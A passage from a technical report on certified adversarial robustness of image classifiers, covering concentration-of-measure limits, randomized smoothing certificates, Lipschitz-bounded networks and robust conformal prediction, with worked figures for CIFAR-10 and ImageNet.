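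Random tests can easily miss rare failures that lie close to ordinary inputs. If the network fails whenever the first coordinate exceeds 4.75, only about one input in a million fails, but half of the tested inputs are within 4.75 of a failure. Adding random noise to the tested inputs hardly helps to find these failures, because a random change of length 4.75 typically moves the first coordinate by only about 0.09. An attacker who knows which coordinate matters can put the whole change into it.

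The Gaussian result is uninformative about failures confined to a small ball, like the one in the earlier argument about covering the cube. At d = 3,072, a ball of radius 1 around a typical input has a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, so it is far smaller than a set with a probability of one in a million. For a p that small, the formula gives a distance of more than 150, but two typical inputs are only about 78 apart.

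### Other distributions with the same property

Isoperimetry, as Bubeck and Sellke define it for their law of robustness, leads to a similar bound. Let f(x) be the distance from x to the nearest failure, cut off at some large value to keep it bounded, and let m be its mean. This function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. It is zero on the failures, so it differs from its mean by m with probability at least p. The isoperimetric inequality then gives p ≤ 2 exp(−dm²/(2c)), or

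m ≤ √(2c ln(2/p)/d).

For inputs of length about 1, with p = 0.01, d = 3,072 and c = 1, the mean distance is at most 0.059. For the earlier example of two small clusters one unit apart, c is at least 554 and the bound is at least 1.38. The bound gives no information in this case because it is larger than the distance between the clusters.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, give a theorem for any distribution and any way of measuring distance. They define the concentration function α(b) as the largest possible share of inputs more than b away from a set that has probability at least one half. If the failure rate p exceeds α(b), more than half of all inputs lie within b of a failure. The proof is short:

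1. Suppose that at least half of all inputs are more than b away from every failure, and call this set S.
2. By the definition of α, the inputs within b of S have probability at least 1 − α(b), which is more than 1 − p.
3. The failures have probability p, so some failure must lie within b of a point in S. This contradicts the choice of S.

Applying the definition of α again, this time to the set of inputs within distance b of a failure, shows that at most a share α(b′) of all inputs lie farther than b + b′ from a failure.

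Suppose inputs have d independent coordinates, each with any distribution, and distance is the number of coordinates that change. An inequality of Talagrand's, which Mahloujifar and colleagues use, shows that at most a share exp(−b²/d)/p of inputs are more than b changes away from a failure, where p is the failure rate. For d = 3,072 and a failure rate of 1%, changing at most 128 values can make at least half of the inputs fail. For a failure rate of one in a million, the number rises to 212. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) proves that an attacker can find suitable changes for such distributions in polynomial time, unless the failure rate is negligible. These results don't directly cover photographs, whose values are far from independent.

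Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, assumes that the inputs of each class satisfy Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality. It limits the cost of turning the inputs' distribution μ into any other distribution ν:

W₂(ν, μ) ≤ σ √(2 KL(ν‖μ)).

Here W₂ is a Wasserstein distance that uses the root-mean-square length of the moves instead of the average. KL is the relative entropy, which measures how much ν differs from μ, and σ acts as a noise level. Let ν be the distribution of the inputs on which the network fails. Its relative entropy is ln(1/p), and turning μ into ν means moving every input to a failure. The root-mean-square distance to the nearest failure is therefore at most σ√(2 ln(1/p)), which is 3.03σ for p = 0.01 and 5.26σ for p = 10⁻⁶.

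The inequality holds for Gaussians, uniform distributions on spheres and other distributions with a log-concave density, which have a single peak. If a Gaussian's standard deviation varies with direction, σ is its largest standard deviation in any direction. If a map with Lipschitz constant M is applied to the distribution, the inequality still holds with σ multiplied by M.

Dohmatob also claims that changing each of the d coordinates by σ√(2 ln(1/p)/d) is enough, but this is false in general. Suppose that a network fails when the first of 3,072 independent standard Gaussian coordinates exceeds 2.33. Its failure rate is 1%, and the claimed change is about 0.055 per coordinate, but an input whose first coordinate is 0 needs a change of 2.33 in that coordinate to reach the failure region. The claim wrongly assumes that a limited Euclidean distance implies a small maximum-coordinate distance,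 when only the converse holds. In Dohmatob's simulation, accuracy did fall near the claimed threshold, probably because every coordinate carried the same small amount of information about the class and the network used many of them.

### Two spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested a case in which they knew the data distribution exactly. They drew points uniformly from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and trained a network with two hidden layers to tell which sphere a point came from. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere.

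A search for errors followed the gradient of the loss while staying on the sphere. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, it found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions the search found no errors, which doesn't prove there were none.

Among error sets of a given size on the sphere, a cap, the part that a flat cut slices off, stays farthest from the other points. Gilmer and colleagues use this to show that for error rate p in dimension d, the average distance to an error is at most of order −Φ⁻¹(p)/√d. Ten million tests on the inner sphere found no errors, so the error rate there is at most 3 in ten million, with 95% confidence. At that rate, the largest possible average distance would be about 0.22, not much more than the measured 0.18.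 Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks with three architectures, and whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to the limit for that rate.

The theorem allows a network to have no errors at all. The experiment included a network that squares its hidden values, which makes its decision boundary an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients. The network is perfect if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. It became perfect when trained on unlimited data. With a million training points, at least 325 coefficients were outside the range, although the estimated error rate was at most 10⁻¹¹. Errors from coefficients that were too high and too low cancelled out at almost every random point, but an attacker could exploit each wrong coefficient separately.

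### Generated images and the cube

Fawzi and colleagues prove a theorem about images that a generator, such as a neural network, produces from Gaussian random numbers. If the generator's inputs are divided in any way into ten equally likely classes, at least half of them lie within 0.36 of another class, although a typical input in 100 dimensions has length 10. If the generator has Lipschitz constant M, each of these inputs and the nearby point in another class produce images at most 0.36M apart. The theorem concerns changes in the predicted class, not errors, so it applies even to a perfect classifier. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) sorts the literature by the same distinction.

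A changed prediction may be correct, because the true class can change as the input changes. The theorem also applies to people, since human vision sorts images into classes too. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if human vision is robust to small changes, a smooth generator with a very high-dimensional input can't be a good model of natural images.

The theorem leaves networks much room to become more robust. With a generator trained on CIFAR-10, it implies that a change of at most 10% of an image's length alters the prediction for at least a quarter of the images. A change of about 0.02% was enough for the two ordinary networks tested, and 0.2% for a network trained on adversarial examples. Even the best network was therefore about 50 times less robust than the theorem allows. The estimate of the generator's smoothness may be conservative, so the true limit could be lower than 10%.

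Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, work directly with images in the unit cube. They assume that the probability density of a class never exceeds some number U, and that the network assigns this class to at most half of the cube. A random image of the class is then misclassified, or within a Euclidean distance ε of an image with a different prediction, with probability at least

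1 − U exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

A class that fills the whole cube uniformly has U = 1, and for ε = 1 the probability is 99.97%. But U can be very large for real classes. Suppose one class of noise images has random colour values between 0 and 0.5, and another has random values between 0.5 and 1. Then U is 2^3,072, or about 10⁹²⁵, and the formula gives no information for ε below 18.4. A network that compares the average brightness with 0.5 separates the two classes perfectly, and a typical image is 13.9 from its decision boundary. These images have 3,072 dimensions, so high dimension alone doesn't make adversarial examples inevitable.

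Shafahi and colleagues make the same point with handwritten digits from MNIST. Replacing each pixel with a 2 by 2 block of identical pixels quadruples the dimension and doubles all distances between images. They prove that the best achievable robustness also doubles, so it stays the same relative to the norm of an image. They also compared enlarged digits with 3,136 pixels to CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 values. Networks for CIFAR-10 were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images.

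### Measuring concentration on real images

Certified networks already rule out one simple model of photographs, in which CIFAR-10 colour values are independent Gaussian numbers with their actual standard deviation of about 0.25. The best LipNeXt in the earlier table misclassifies 7.3% of test images. Under this model, that error rate would put at least 59% of images within 108/255 of a failure. At most 41% could then have a certificate at that radius, but LipNeXt certifies 55.8%.

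Photographs differ from this model mainly because their pixels vary together. Suppose average brightness is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1. Brightening every value by 0.1 moves an image by 5.5 in Euclidean distance, so the standard deviation in this direction is 5.5 instead of 0.25. If a network fails only on the brightest 1% of photographs, half of all photographs are at least 12.9 from a failure. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 could make only about 2.2% of photographs fail.

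Gilmer and colleagues found such a set for MNIST by taking the direction in which the digits vary most and cutting off the 1% of images at one end. The average distance from a test image to this set was 6.59, so no theorem can guarantee that every set containing 1% of the digits has a smaller average distance. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from a test image to the nearest error was 1.3. For a network trained on adversarial examples, the estimated distance was 5.0, although its error rate was 1.4%. For these digits, unlike for the spheres, the distance to an error can grow without the error rate falling.

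*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) turns this idea into a general method. The method searches a family of simple sets for one that contains at least a given share of the images and has as few other images as possible near it. The estimate converges to the true concentration as the sample and the family of sets grow together. In most settings, the best trained networks were much less robust than the estimated limit.

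The limit depends on how good the search is. On CIFAR-10, 18.1% of images were in the best set from the 2019 method or could be moved into it by changing each coordinate by at most 8/255. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) searched half-spaces and found a set for which this share is only 6.3%. A classifier that failed exactly on this set would be correct and robust on 93.7% of images, close to its accuracy without an attacker. The paper concludes that concentration is not an important reason why existing classifiers are vulnerable on the image benchmarks it studied.

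This is strong evidence against inevitability on CIFAR-10, because one set is enough to refute a claim about all sets. It doesn't show that anyone can train such a classifier, which the 2021 paper leaves open. The inputs on which real networks fail probably don't form a half-space. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) objects that the standard definition of concentration ignores the labels, so the sets that achieve the limit may not resemble the errors of any realistic classifier. The limit for trainable networks may therefore be lower than 93.7%.

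Evidence that photographs concentrate is weaker. Dohmatob trained a network on MNIST to 98% accuracy and found that its accuracy under attack fell slowly at first and then suddenly, as his theory predicts. But accuracy also falls suddenly if most images merely happen to be at similar distances from the decision boundary. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) notes that MNIST may not satisfy his assumption.

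*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies the same kind of geometry to random convolutional networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, presents the theorem for spheres and concludes that it probably doesn't explain adversarial examples in practice by itself.

### Localized data

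The noise images with separate brightness ranges were easy to classify robustly because each class filled only a tiny part of the cube. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localized in a similar way, with most of its probability in a set of very small volume. This report uses "localized" because the paper's term, "concentrated", means nearly the opposite in concentration of measure.

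Suppose the inputs lie in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, and let S be the inputs of one class that the network classifies correctly despite any change of up to ε. The network must assign every point within ε of S to this class, and all these points must lie inside the ball. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality sets a minimum on how much a set's volume grows when the set expands, so S fills at most (1 − ε)^d of the ball. For ε = 0.01 and d = 3,072, this share is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴.

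Localized classes can still overlap, so localization alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists. But suppose a share 1 − δ of each class lies in its own set, and any two of these sets are more than 2r apart. A classifier that picks the class with the nearest set is then correct for all inputs in these sets, even after a change of up to r. Photographs are localized, because almost every point in the cube looks like static. It is less clear whether their classes are far enough apart and whether training can find the boundary between them.

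### What a tester can conclude

A tester who has seen no failures can't use concentration to prove that most inputs are near a failure. The theorems need a lower bound on the failure rate, but a test without failures gives only an upper bound, so the true rate may be zero. Ten failures in 10,000 independent tests show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at least 0.00054. If the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in each coordinate, at least half of them are then within 3.27 of a failure. Without knowledge of the distribution, the ten failures give no bound on this distance.

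Isoperimetry gives only an upper limit on the distance from most inputs to the nearest failure. The true distance may be much smaller, as in the example at the beginning of this section. Proving that most inputs are far from any failure requires a lower limit. Knowing the distribution doesn't help with that, so the limit has to come from a property of the network, such as a Lipschitz bound.

A tester can put a lower bound on the share of inputs that have a failure nearby without using isoperimetry or a Lipschitz bound. The tester draws 1,000 inputs at random from the input distribution and runs an attack on each. If the attack finds a failure within distance r of 300 of them, then, with 95% confidence, at least 27% of all inputs from that distribution have a failure within r. The other 700 inputs may also have failures within r that the attack missed.

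A tester can refute strong concentration by fixing a set, drawing new images, and counting how many lie in or near the set. Confirming concentration is much harder because the claim covers every possible set, including irregular ones that no search has tried. Wrongly assuming that photographs concentrate may lead a tester to give up on a robust network that could exist, but it can't make a vulnerable network appear safe.

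## Certifying by adding random noise to the input

Randomized smoothing gets a Lipschitz bound from random noise rather than from a network's weights. It builds a new classifier by taking a vote over many noisy copies of the input, and the noise limits how fast the vote can change as the input changes. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the best possible certified radius for Gaussian noise. The certificate covers every input within that radius, but it is computed from a random sample, so it has a confidence level.

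Let f be any classifier (the base classifier), and let ε be noise whose coordinates are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g assigns to an image x the class that f is most likely to give to x + ε. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of the image, run f on each, and call the most common class A.
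2. Draw 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many of them f assigns to A.
3. From this count, compute p_A, an exact binomial lower bound on A's true share of the votes, at 99.9% confidence.
4. If p_A is above 1/2, certify that g assigns A to every image within a Euclidean distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise abstain.

Using the same copies to choose A and to bound its share would repeat the mistake of choosing a claim after seeing the results.

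Suppose σ is 0.25 and f assigns 99,000 of the 100,000 copies to "cat". Then p_A is about 0.989, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.29, and the certified radius is 0.57, or about four times 36/255. The noise has a typical length of 0.25 × 55.4, or 13.9, which is much larger than the changes it protects against.

The certificate applies only to g. The classifier f may still misclassify the clean image or change its answer after a tiny change to it, so the guarantee holds in practice only if the deployed system uses the noisy vote.

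### Why the vote changes slowly

Changing the image from x to x + δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. To be valid for any base classifier, the certificate must allow for the one that gives A a share p_A of the votes around x and the smallest possible share around x + δ. The ratio of the two Gaussian densities at a point depends only on the point's position along δ, and it rises in that direction. The worst base classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and answers A only on the near side. (This is a case of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics.)

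In the example, the boundary would lie 2.29 standard deviations from x. Moving the image towards it leaves A with a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which is above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Only the position along δ matters, so d doesn't appear in the formula.

The same argument gives a Lipschitz bound. Let s(x) be the exact share of votes for some class. For any two images x and x′,

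|Φ⁻¹(s(x)) − Φ⁻¹(s(x′))| ≤ ‖x − x′‖/σ.

The transformed share Φ⁻¹(s) thus has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the base classifier is. This holds even for a network whose layer norms multiply to 59,049, or for a discontinuous function. The certified radius is again a margin divided by a Lipschitz bound. The margin is Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(1/2), which equals Φ⁻¹(p_A) because Φ⁻¹(1/2) is zero.

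*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves the bound for σ = 1 using the gradient of the transformed share. It also shows that the untransformed share has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π), about 0.8. But a share can exceed 1/2 by at most 1/2, so the bound on the untransformed share cannot certify a radius above 0.63σ. With the transformation, the certified radius grows without limit as the share approaches 1.

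If we know only that A's share under f is at least p_A, no larger radius is valid, because f might be the classifier with the flat boundary. A separate upper bound p_B on the share of every other class would give a radius of σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))/2. Cohen and colleagues set p_B to 1 − p_A, which makes the radius only slightly smaller because most of the remaining votes usually go to a single class.

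### What the sampling assumes

The earlier bound on the failure rate required test images from the same distribution as the images in use. Smoothing needs no assumption about how images are distributed, because the randomness in its guarantee comes from noise that the certifier draws. The certifier can draw as many independent samples as needed from exactly the distribution in the theorem. The image can be anything, including a photograph, static, or something an attacker designed.

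The noise must still be independent of the image. An attacker who can predict the output of the random number generator can look for an image on which those 100,000 draws give a misleading count. The certifier should therefore draw new noise after receiving the image.

The confidence level applies to each certificate separately. With a 0.1% chance of error per image, certifying 10,000 images may produce up to ten false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues give a correction for the certified accuracy of a whole test set. For 10,000 images at 99.9% confidence, the correction lowers that accuracy by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

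Hu and colleagues argue that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. An attacker who can submit thousands of images may indeed find one with a false certificate. Hu and colleagues also argue that lowering the rate takes significantly more noisy copies, but reducing it from one in a thousand to one in ten million takes only 2.3 times as many to reach the same maximum radius.

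### The ceiling on the radius

Even if every sampled noisy copy gets the same answer, the share of all possible noisy copies that would get it may be below 1. If all n sampled copies agree, the lower bound on this share at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). For n = 100,000, this is 0.99993, so the largest radius the procedure can certify is 3.81σ.

| Noisy copies | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
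| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1 million | 4.35σ |
| 10 million | 4.83σ |

At the lower end of the table, using ten times as many copies increases the certified radius by only about half a σ. The simplest way to certify larger radii is therefore to add more noise, but this makes the images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer network trained separately for each noise level. The next table gives the percentage of test images that the smoothed classifier got right with at least a given certified radius.

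| σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 14 |

The zeros come from the ceiling. At σ = 0.25 it is 0.95, so nothing can reach a radius of 1, however stable the classifier is. On ImageNet, σ = 0.5 gave a clean accuracy of 57% and a certified accuracy of 37% at radius 1, while σ = 1 gave 44% and 33%. The larger noise level was the only one to certify anything at radius 2, where it reached 19%. (A summary table in the same paper attributes this 19% to σ = 0.5, which must be a mistake, because the ceiling there is 1.91.)

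The base network has to be trained on noisy images. A network trained without noise may classify copies of a photograph with noise of length 13.9 badly, and the smoothed classifier then has poor accuracy or abstains. Cohen and colleagues trained each network with the same noise level they used to certify it. Training with other levels lowered the certified accuracy, and too little noise seemed to lower it more than too much.

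### Computation

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image, which took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet with a graphics card of the time. At that speed, certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 42 hours, and the 50,000 ImageNet images about 64 days. They therefore certified only 500 ImageNet images, which gives each accuracy a sampling error of about 4 percentage points. A network with a known Lipschitz constant L needs only one evaluation per image.

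Predicting a class without a radius is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 copies. The procedure abstains when the two leading classes are too close, which keeps the chance of returning a class other than g's to at most 0.1%. It abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays inside the certified radius can't change the class that g assigns, but may be able to reduce its lead to almost nothing. The sampled vote will then often end in an abstention. If abstaining is harmful, for example because it stops a vehicle, the certificate should require a minimum lead at every point in the ball. For a lead of at least 10 percentage points over all other classes combined, A's share must stay above 0.55, which shortens the radius by σΦ⁻¹(0.55), about 0.13σ.

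### What happens in high dimension

Gaussian smoothing certifies a Euclidean radius, and dividing it by √d gives the certified change per coordinate. In the example, a radius of 0.57 becomes a change of 2.6/255 per coordinate. Several papers from 2020 prove that noise designed for the maximum-coordinate distance offers only limited gains.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider noise drawn independently for each coordinate from a symmetric distribution with standard deviation σ. Their proof uses a base classifier that looks only at the sum of all coordinates. The noise in this sum has a standard deviation of σ√d, while raising every coordinate by s raises the sum by sd. A change of a few times σ/√d per coordinate is therefore enough to alter the vote. If A has a share p of the votes and one other class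 has the rest, no such noise can certify a change per coordinate larger than

σ / √(2d(1 − p)).

For σ = 0.25, p = 0.99 and d = 3,072 the limit is 8.1/255, about three times what Gaussian noise certifies.

Uniform noise can be far worse than Gaussian noise. If each coordinate's noise is uniform between −b and b, the noisy copies of an image fill a cube. Shifting the cube by s in every coordinate leaves an overlap of only (1 − s/(2b))^d of its volume, so when d is large, even a tiny shift can leave almost no overlap. Kumar and colleagues derive a limit of 2b/d on the certifiable change per coordinate, whatever the vote. For σ = 0.25 this limit is 0.07/255, far below the 1/255 step between stored pixel values.

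Yet uniform noise works well for a third distance, the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates, so the choice of noise should depend on the distance being certified. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) used uniform noise to certify 43% of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 2 in this distance, compared with 16% for the Laplace noise of earlier work.

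The result of Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, also covers noise whose coordinates depend on one another. Suppose that smoothing must protect every base classifier against changes of up to s per coordinate, whenever the leading class is ahead by more than a share Δ of the votes. Shifting the noise by such a change can then alter its distribution by at most Δ in total variation, since otherwise some base classifier could detect the shift and change the vote. Blum and colleagues deduce that the average variance per coordinate must be at least

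s²d(1 − Δ) / (800Δ²).

The required noise variance grows in proportion to d, while colour values stay between 0 and 1. With s = 8/255 and Δ = 0.5, the standard deviation must be at least 0.09 for CIFAR-10 images and 0.61 for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. A network can still classify many images with noise of 0.09, so the theorem rules out little at CIFAR-10's size. At the larger size, the noise would be more than twice the typical variation in colour values.

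Yang and colleagues object that needing large noise is only indirect evidence, because a network might classify well despite the noise. Their theorem limits certified accuracy directly. If the certificate uses only the shares of the votes, smoothing in high dimension can't achieve more than trivial certified accuracy when each coordinate can change by more than the order of 1/√d. This is true for every noise distribution, even one that varies from image to image.

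For the Euclidean distance, Kumar and colleagues' bound for independent noise contains no d. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) still describes the Euclidean radius as shrinking like 1/√d, and responds by smoothing two smaller versions of the image instead of the full one. It relies on a 2021 theorem by Wu and coauthors (a different Wu from the one behind the extension of the law of robustness) for noise that is symmetric about the origin. The theorem limits the certified radius to 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a fraction of the noise about equal to A's share of the votes. But for Gaussian noise with fixed σ, the ball's radius grows like σ√d, so the limit stays near 5σ in any high dimension. In the example, the ball's radius is about 14.3 and the limit is 1.29. The certified radius shrinks only if the total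 length of the noise stays fixed while d grows.

Higher-resolution images can usually tolerate noise with a larger standard deviation σ. Cohen and colleagues prove this for a classifier that first averages each 2 by 2 block of pixels. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation. At double the resolution, the classifier can therefore use twice the σ with the same vote, which doubles its certified radius. Since √d also doubles, the certified change per coordinate stays the same. The factor 1/√d is therefore a real loss only when the extra coordinates don't make the image easier to recognise under noise.

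These theorems don't rule out robust classifiers. They allow the base classifier to be the worst one consistent with the votes, which a trained network is unlikely to be. They also don't apply to a network with a Lipschitz bound proven directly for the maximum-coordinate distance.

### Certificates that use more information

A radius certified from the vote shares alone can be much smaller than the true one. Suppose f returns "cat" for inputs within 14.27 of x and for no others. With σ = 0.25, 99% of the noisy copies lie in this ball, so the certified radius is 0.58, ignoring sampling error. But a change of length r is almost perpendicular to typical noise, so it increases the typical distance from x only from 13.9 to about √(13.9² + r²). "Cat" therefore keeps its majority until r is about 3.4, nearly six times the certified radius.

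A flat boundary 0.58 from x also produces 99% of votes for "cat", and there the certificate is exact. That share alone cannot distinguish the two cases, whatever the method, but measuring the share at a second noise level does. At σ = 0.26, it falls to about 22% for the ball but only to 98.7% for the flat boundary.

*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) develops the theory of collecting more information about the base classifier than a single vote provides. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), a survey, lists double sampling randomized smoothing, a related practical method, as a possible solution with proofs. The additional measurements require more noisy copies and more complex calculations, and they help only if the boundary around the image is favourable.

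Another response is to discard dimensions. The survey describes a 2022 method by Pfrommer and others that improves the guarantees by assuming photographs lie near a low-dimensional set. In the simplest version, a linear projection P reduces the image to k numbers before classification. Changes that P removes can't affect the vote, so the certificate covers every change δ for which Pδ is shorter than the certified radius, however long δ is. The certified region is therefore an infinitely long cylinder instead of a ball.

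The certificate is valid for any image, so the assumption about photographs affects only the accuracy. However, the gain for the maximum-coordinate distance can be small. Even if P keeps only one random direction, changing every coordinate by s can move the image by about 0.8s√d along that direction.

### Smoothing and Lipschitz networks at the same radius

The next table compares the 2019 smoothing results with LipNeXt, using the best network at each radius. The smoothing results for CIFAR-10 are estimates, interpolated linearly between the published radii. The range for ImageNet at 36/255 comes from the accuracies at radii 0 and 0.5, since certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows.

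| Benchmark | Radius | Smoothing, 2019 | LipNeXt, no extra images | LipNeXt, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | about 70 | 73.2 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | about 58 | 59.2 | 68.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | about 48 | 45.9 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 49 to 67 | 41.2 | – |
| ImageNet | 1 | 37 | 22.4 | – |

On CIFAR-10, the methods perform similarly when neither uses extra images. LipNeXt has a clear lead when it also trains on generated images, which the smoothing networks didn't have. On ImageNet, smoothing is ahead by about 15 points at radius 1, much more than its sampling error. Cohen and colleagues used a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters, trained on ImageNet alone, while the LipNeXt in that row has 2 billion parameters.

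This is probably because smoothing does not restrict the layers of the base network. A Lipschitz network must keep every layer from stretching distances, and this seems to reduce accuracy more when there are 1,000 classes to separate.

The comparison probably understates what smoothing can do now. Hu and colleagues note that later methods improved the results further by first removing the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to reconstruct images from noisy versions. Such a model may have learned from images outside the benchmark, so a fair comparison with a Lipschitz network would require training both methods on the same data. In experiments by Yang and colleagues that measured perturbations by the sum of absolute changes to the input, pretraining or additional unlabelled images changed smoothing's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by between −1 and 5 points.

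Smoothing still has practical disadvantages. In their tutorial, Brau and colleagues name its heavy computation and its probabilistic guarantee as the two obstacles to using it. The computation is the more serious obstacle for a system that must certify each input as it arrives, because 100,000 evaluations per image take too long when a camera delivers 30 images a second.

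## Combining a Lipschitz bound with a random sample

A certified radius rules out failure for every small change to one image. A random sample of images lets us estimate how often this holds across many images. Together they support the claim that, for at least a stated share of inputs drawn like the sample, no change within a stated distance causes a failure. The proof doesn't require covering the input space or knowing where the failures lie.

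### A binomial bound on certified accuracy

The simplest procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the network, a proven Lipschitz bound L and a radius r.
2. Draw N new labelled images independently from the distribution that the claim should cover.
3. Compute the margin M of each image. The image passes if the network classifies it correctly and its certified radius, M/(√2 L), is at least r.
4. Count the images that pass and compute an exact binomial lower bound on the probability that a new image passes.

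Suppose that 4,120 of 10,000 images pass at r = 36/255, the same share as for the largest LipNeXt on ImageNet. The other 5,880 count as failures, and the Clopper–Pearson formula bounds their true rate by 59.7% at 95% confidence. The joint claim is therefore

P(the network classifies X + δ correctly for every δ with ‖δ‖ < r) ≥ 0.403,

where X is a new image from the same distribution.

The condition "for every δ" is inside the probability, so the claim holds even if an attacker studies the network and the image before choosing δ. But the 40.3% applies only to the sampled distribution. Some of the remaining images may also be robust, even though their certificates are too small to guarantee it.

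A tester who picks r after seeing the results needs a bound that holds for all radii at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality provides one. With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the lower bound at every radius is the measured certified accuracy minus 1.22 percentage points. If the CIFAR-10 test images were a fresh sample, the best LipNeXt would have certified accuracies of at least 80.4%, 67.3% and 54.5% at the three radii in the earlier table.

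### Robust conformal prediction

A claim about 40% of images is of limited use to someone who needs an answer for every image. Robust conformal prediction instead fixes the coverage, for example at 90%, and makes the prediction sets large enough to achieve that coverage even under attack.

Ordinary split conformal prediction keeps class y if its score s(x, y), which is high when the class fits badly, is at most a threshold q. An attacker can remove the true class from the set by pushing its score above q. If the score has a Lipschitz constant of at most K as a function of the image, a change of length up to r can raise it by at most Kr. The robust method therefore keeps every class with

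s(x̃, y) ≤ q + Kr,

where x̃ is the image received. If the ordinary set for the original image contains the true class, so does the robust set for x̃. The 90% coverage therefore carries over to any attack of size r, but it is still an average over images.

Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, apply this rule to networks in which each class score F_y has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Their method, lip-rcp, uses the score

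s(x, y) = 1 − sigmoid((F_y(x) − b)/T),

where the sigmoid function maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and b and T are constants. This gives K = L/(4T), where L bounds the Lipschitz constant of each F_y. A tighter version adds Lr to F_y before applying the sigmoid. Since the sigmoid always increases, b and T then have no effect on the sets. If the ordinary method keeps the classes with F_y of at least 0.40, the robust one keeps those with F_y of at least 0.40 − Lr, which is 0.37 for L = 1 and r = 0.03.

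On CIFAR-10 with r = 0.03 and a target of 90%, a network with 25 million parameters produced sets that averaged 1.72 classes and contained the true class 94.9% of the time. With a score based on softmax, which turns the ten class scores into probabilities that sum to 1, the average was 2.38 classes. The bound for that score must allow for an attacker who raises one class score and lowers all the others by the full Lr at once. An ordinary ResNet50 with no protection against attacks averaged 1.14 classes for 90% coverage.

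ImageNet was much harder. With r = 0.02, about a seventh of 36/255, the sets contained 111 of the 1,000 classes on average and included the true class 97.4% of the time. Sets that large rarely identify what the photograph shows. However, the method took only 0.012 seconds per image.

### Bounds from noise and from verifiers

Random noise can also provide the bound on the score. Gendler and others introduced robust conformal prediction in 2022 with RSCP, which averages the score over noisy copies of the image and applies Φ⁻¹ to the average. As in randomized smoothing, the result has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, so the threshold rises by r/σ. Massena and colleagues note that RSCP estimates the average from a finite number of copies without allowing for sampling error, so its guarantee isn't strict. Yan and others corrected this in 2024. They also proposed a transformation of the scores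 and a training method that, according to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), make the sets significantly smaller.

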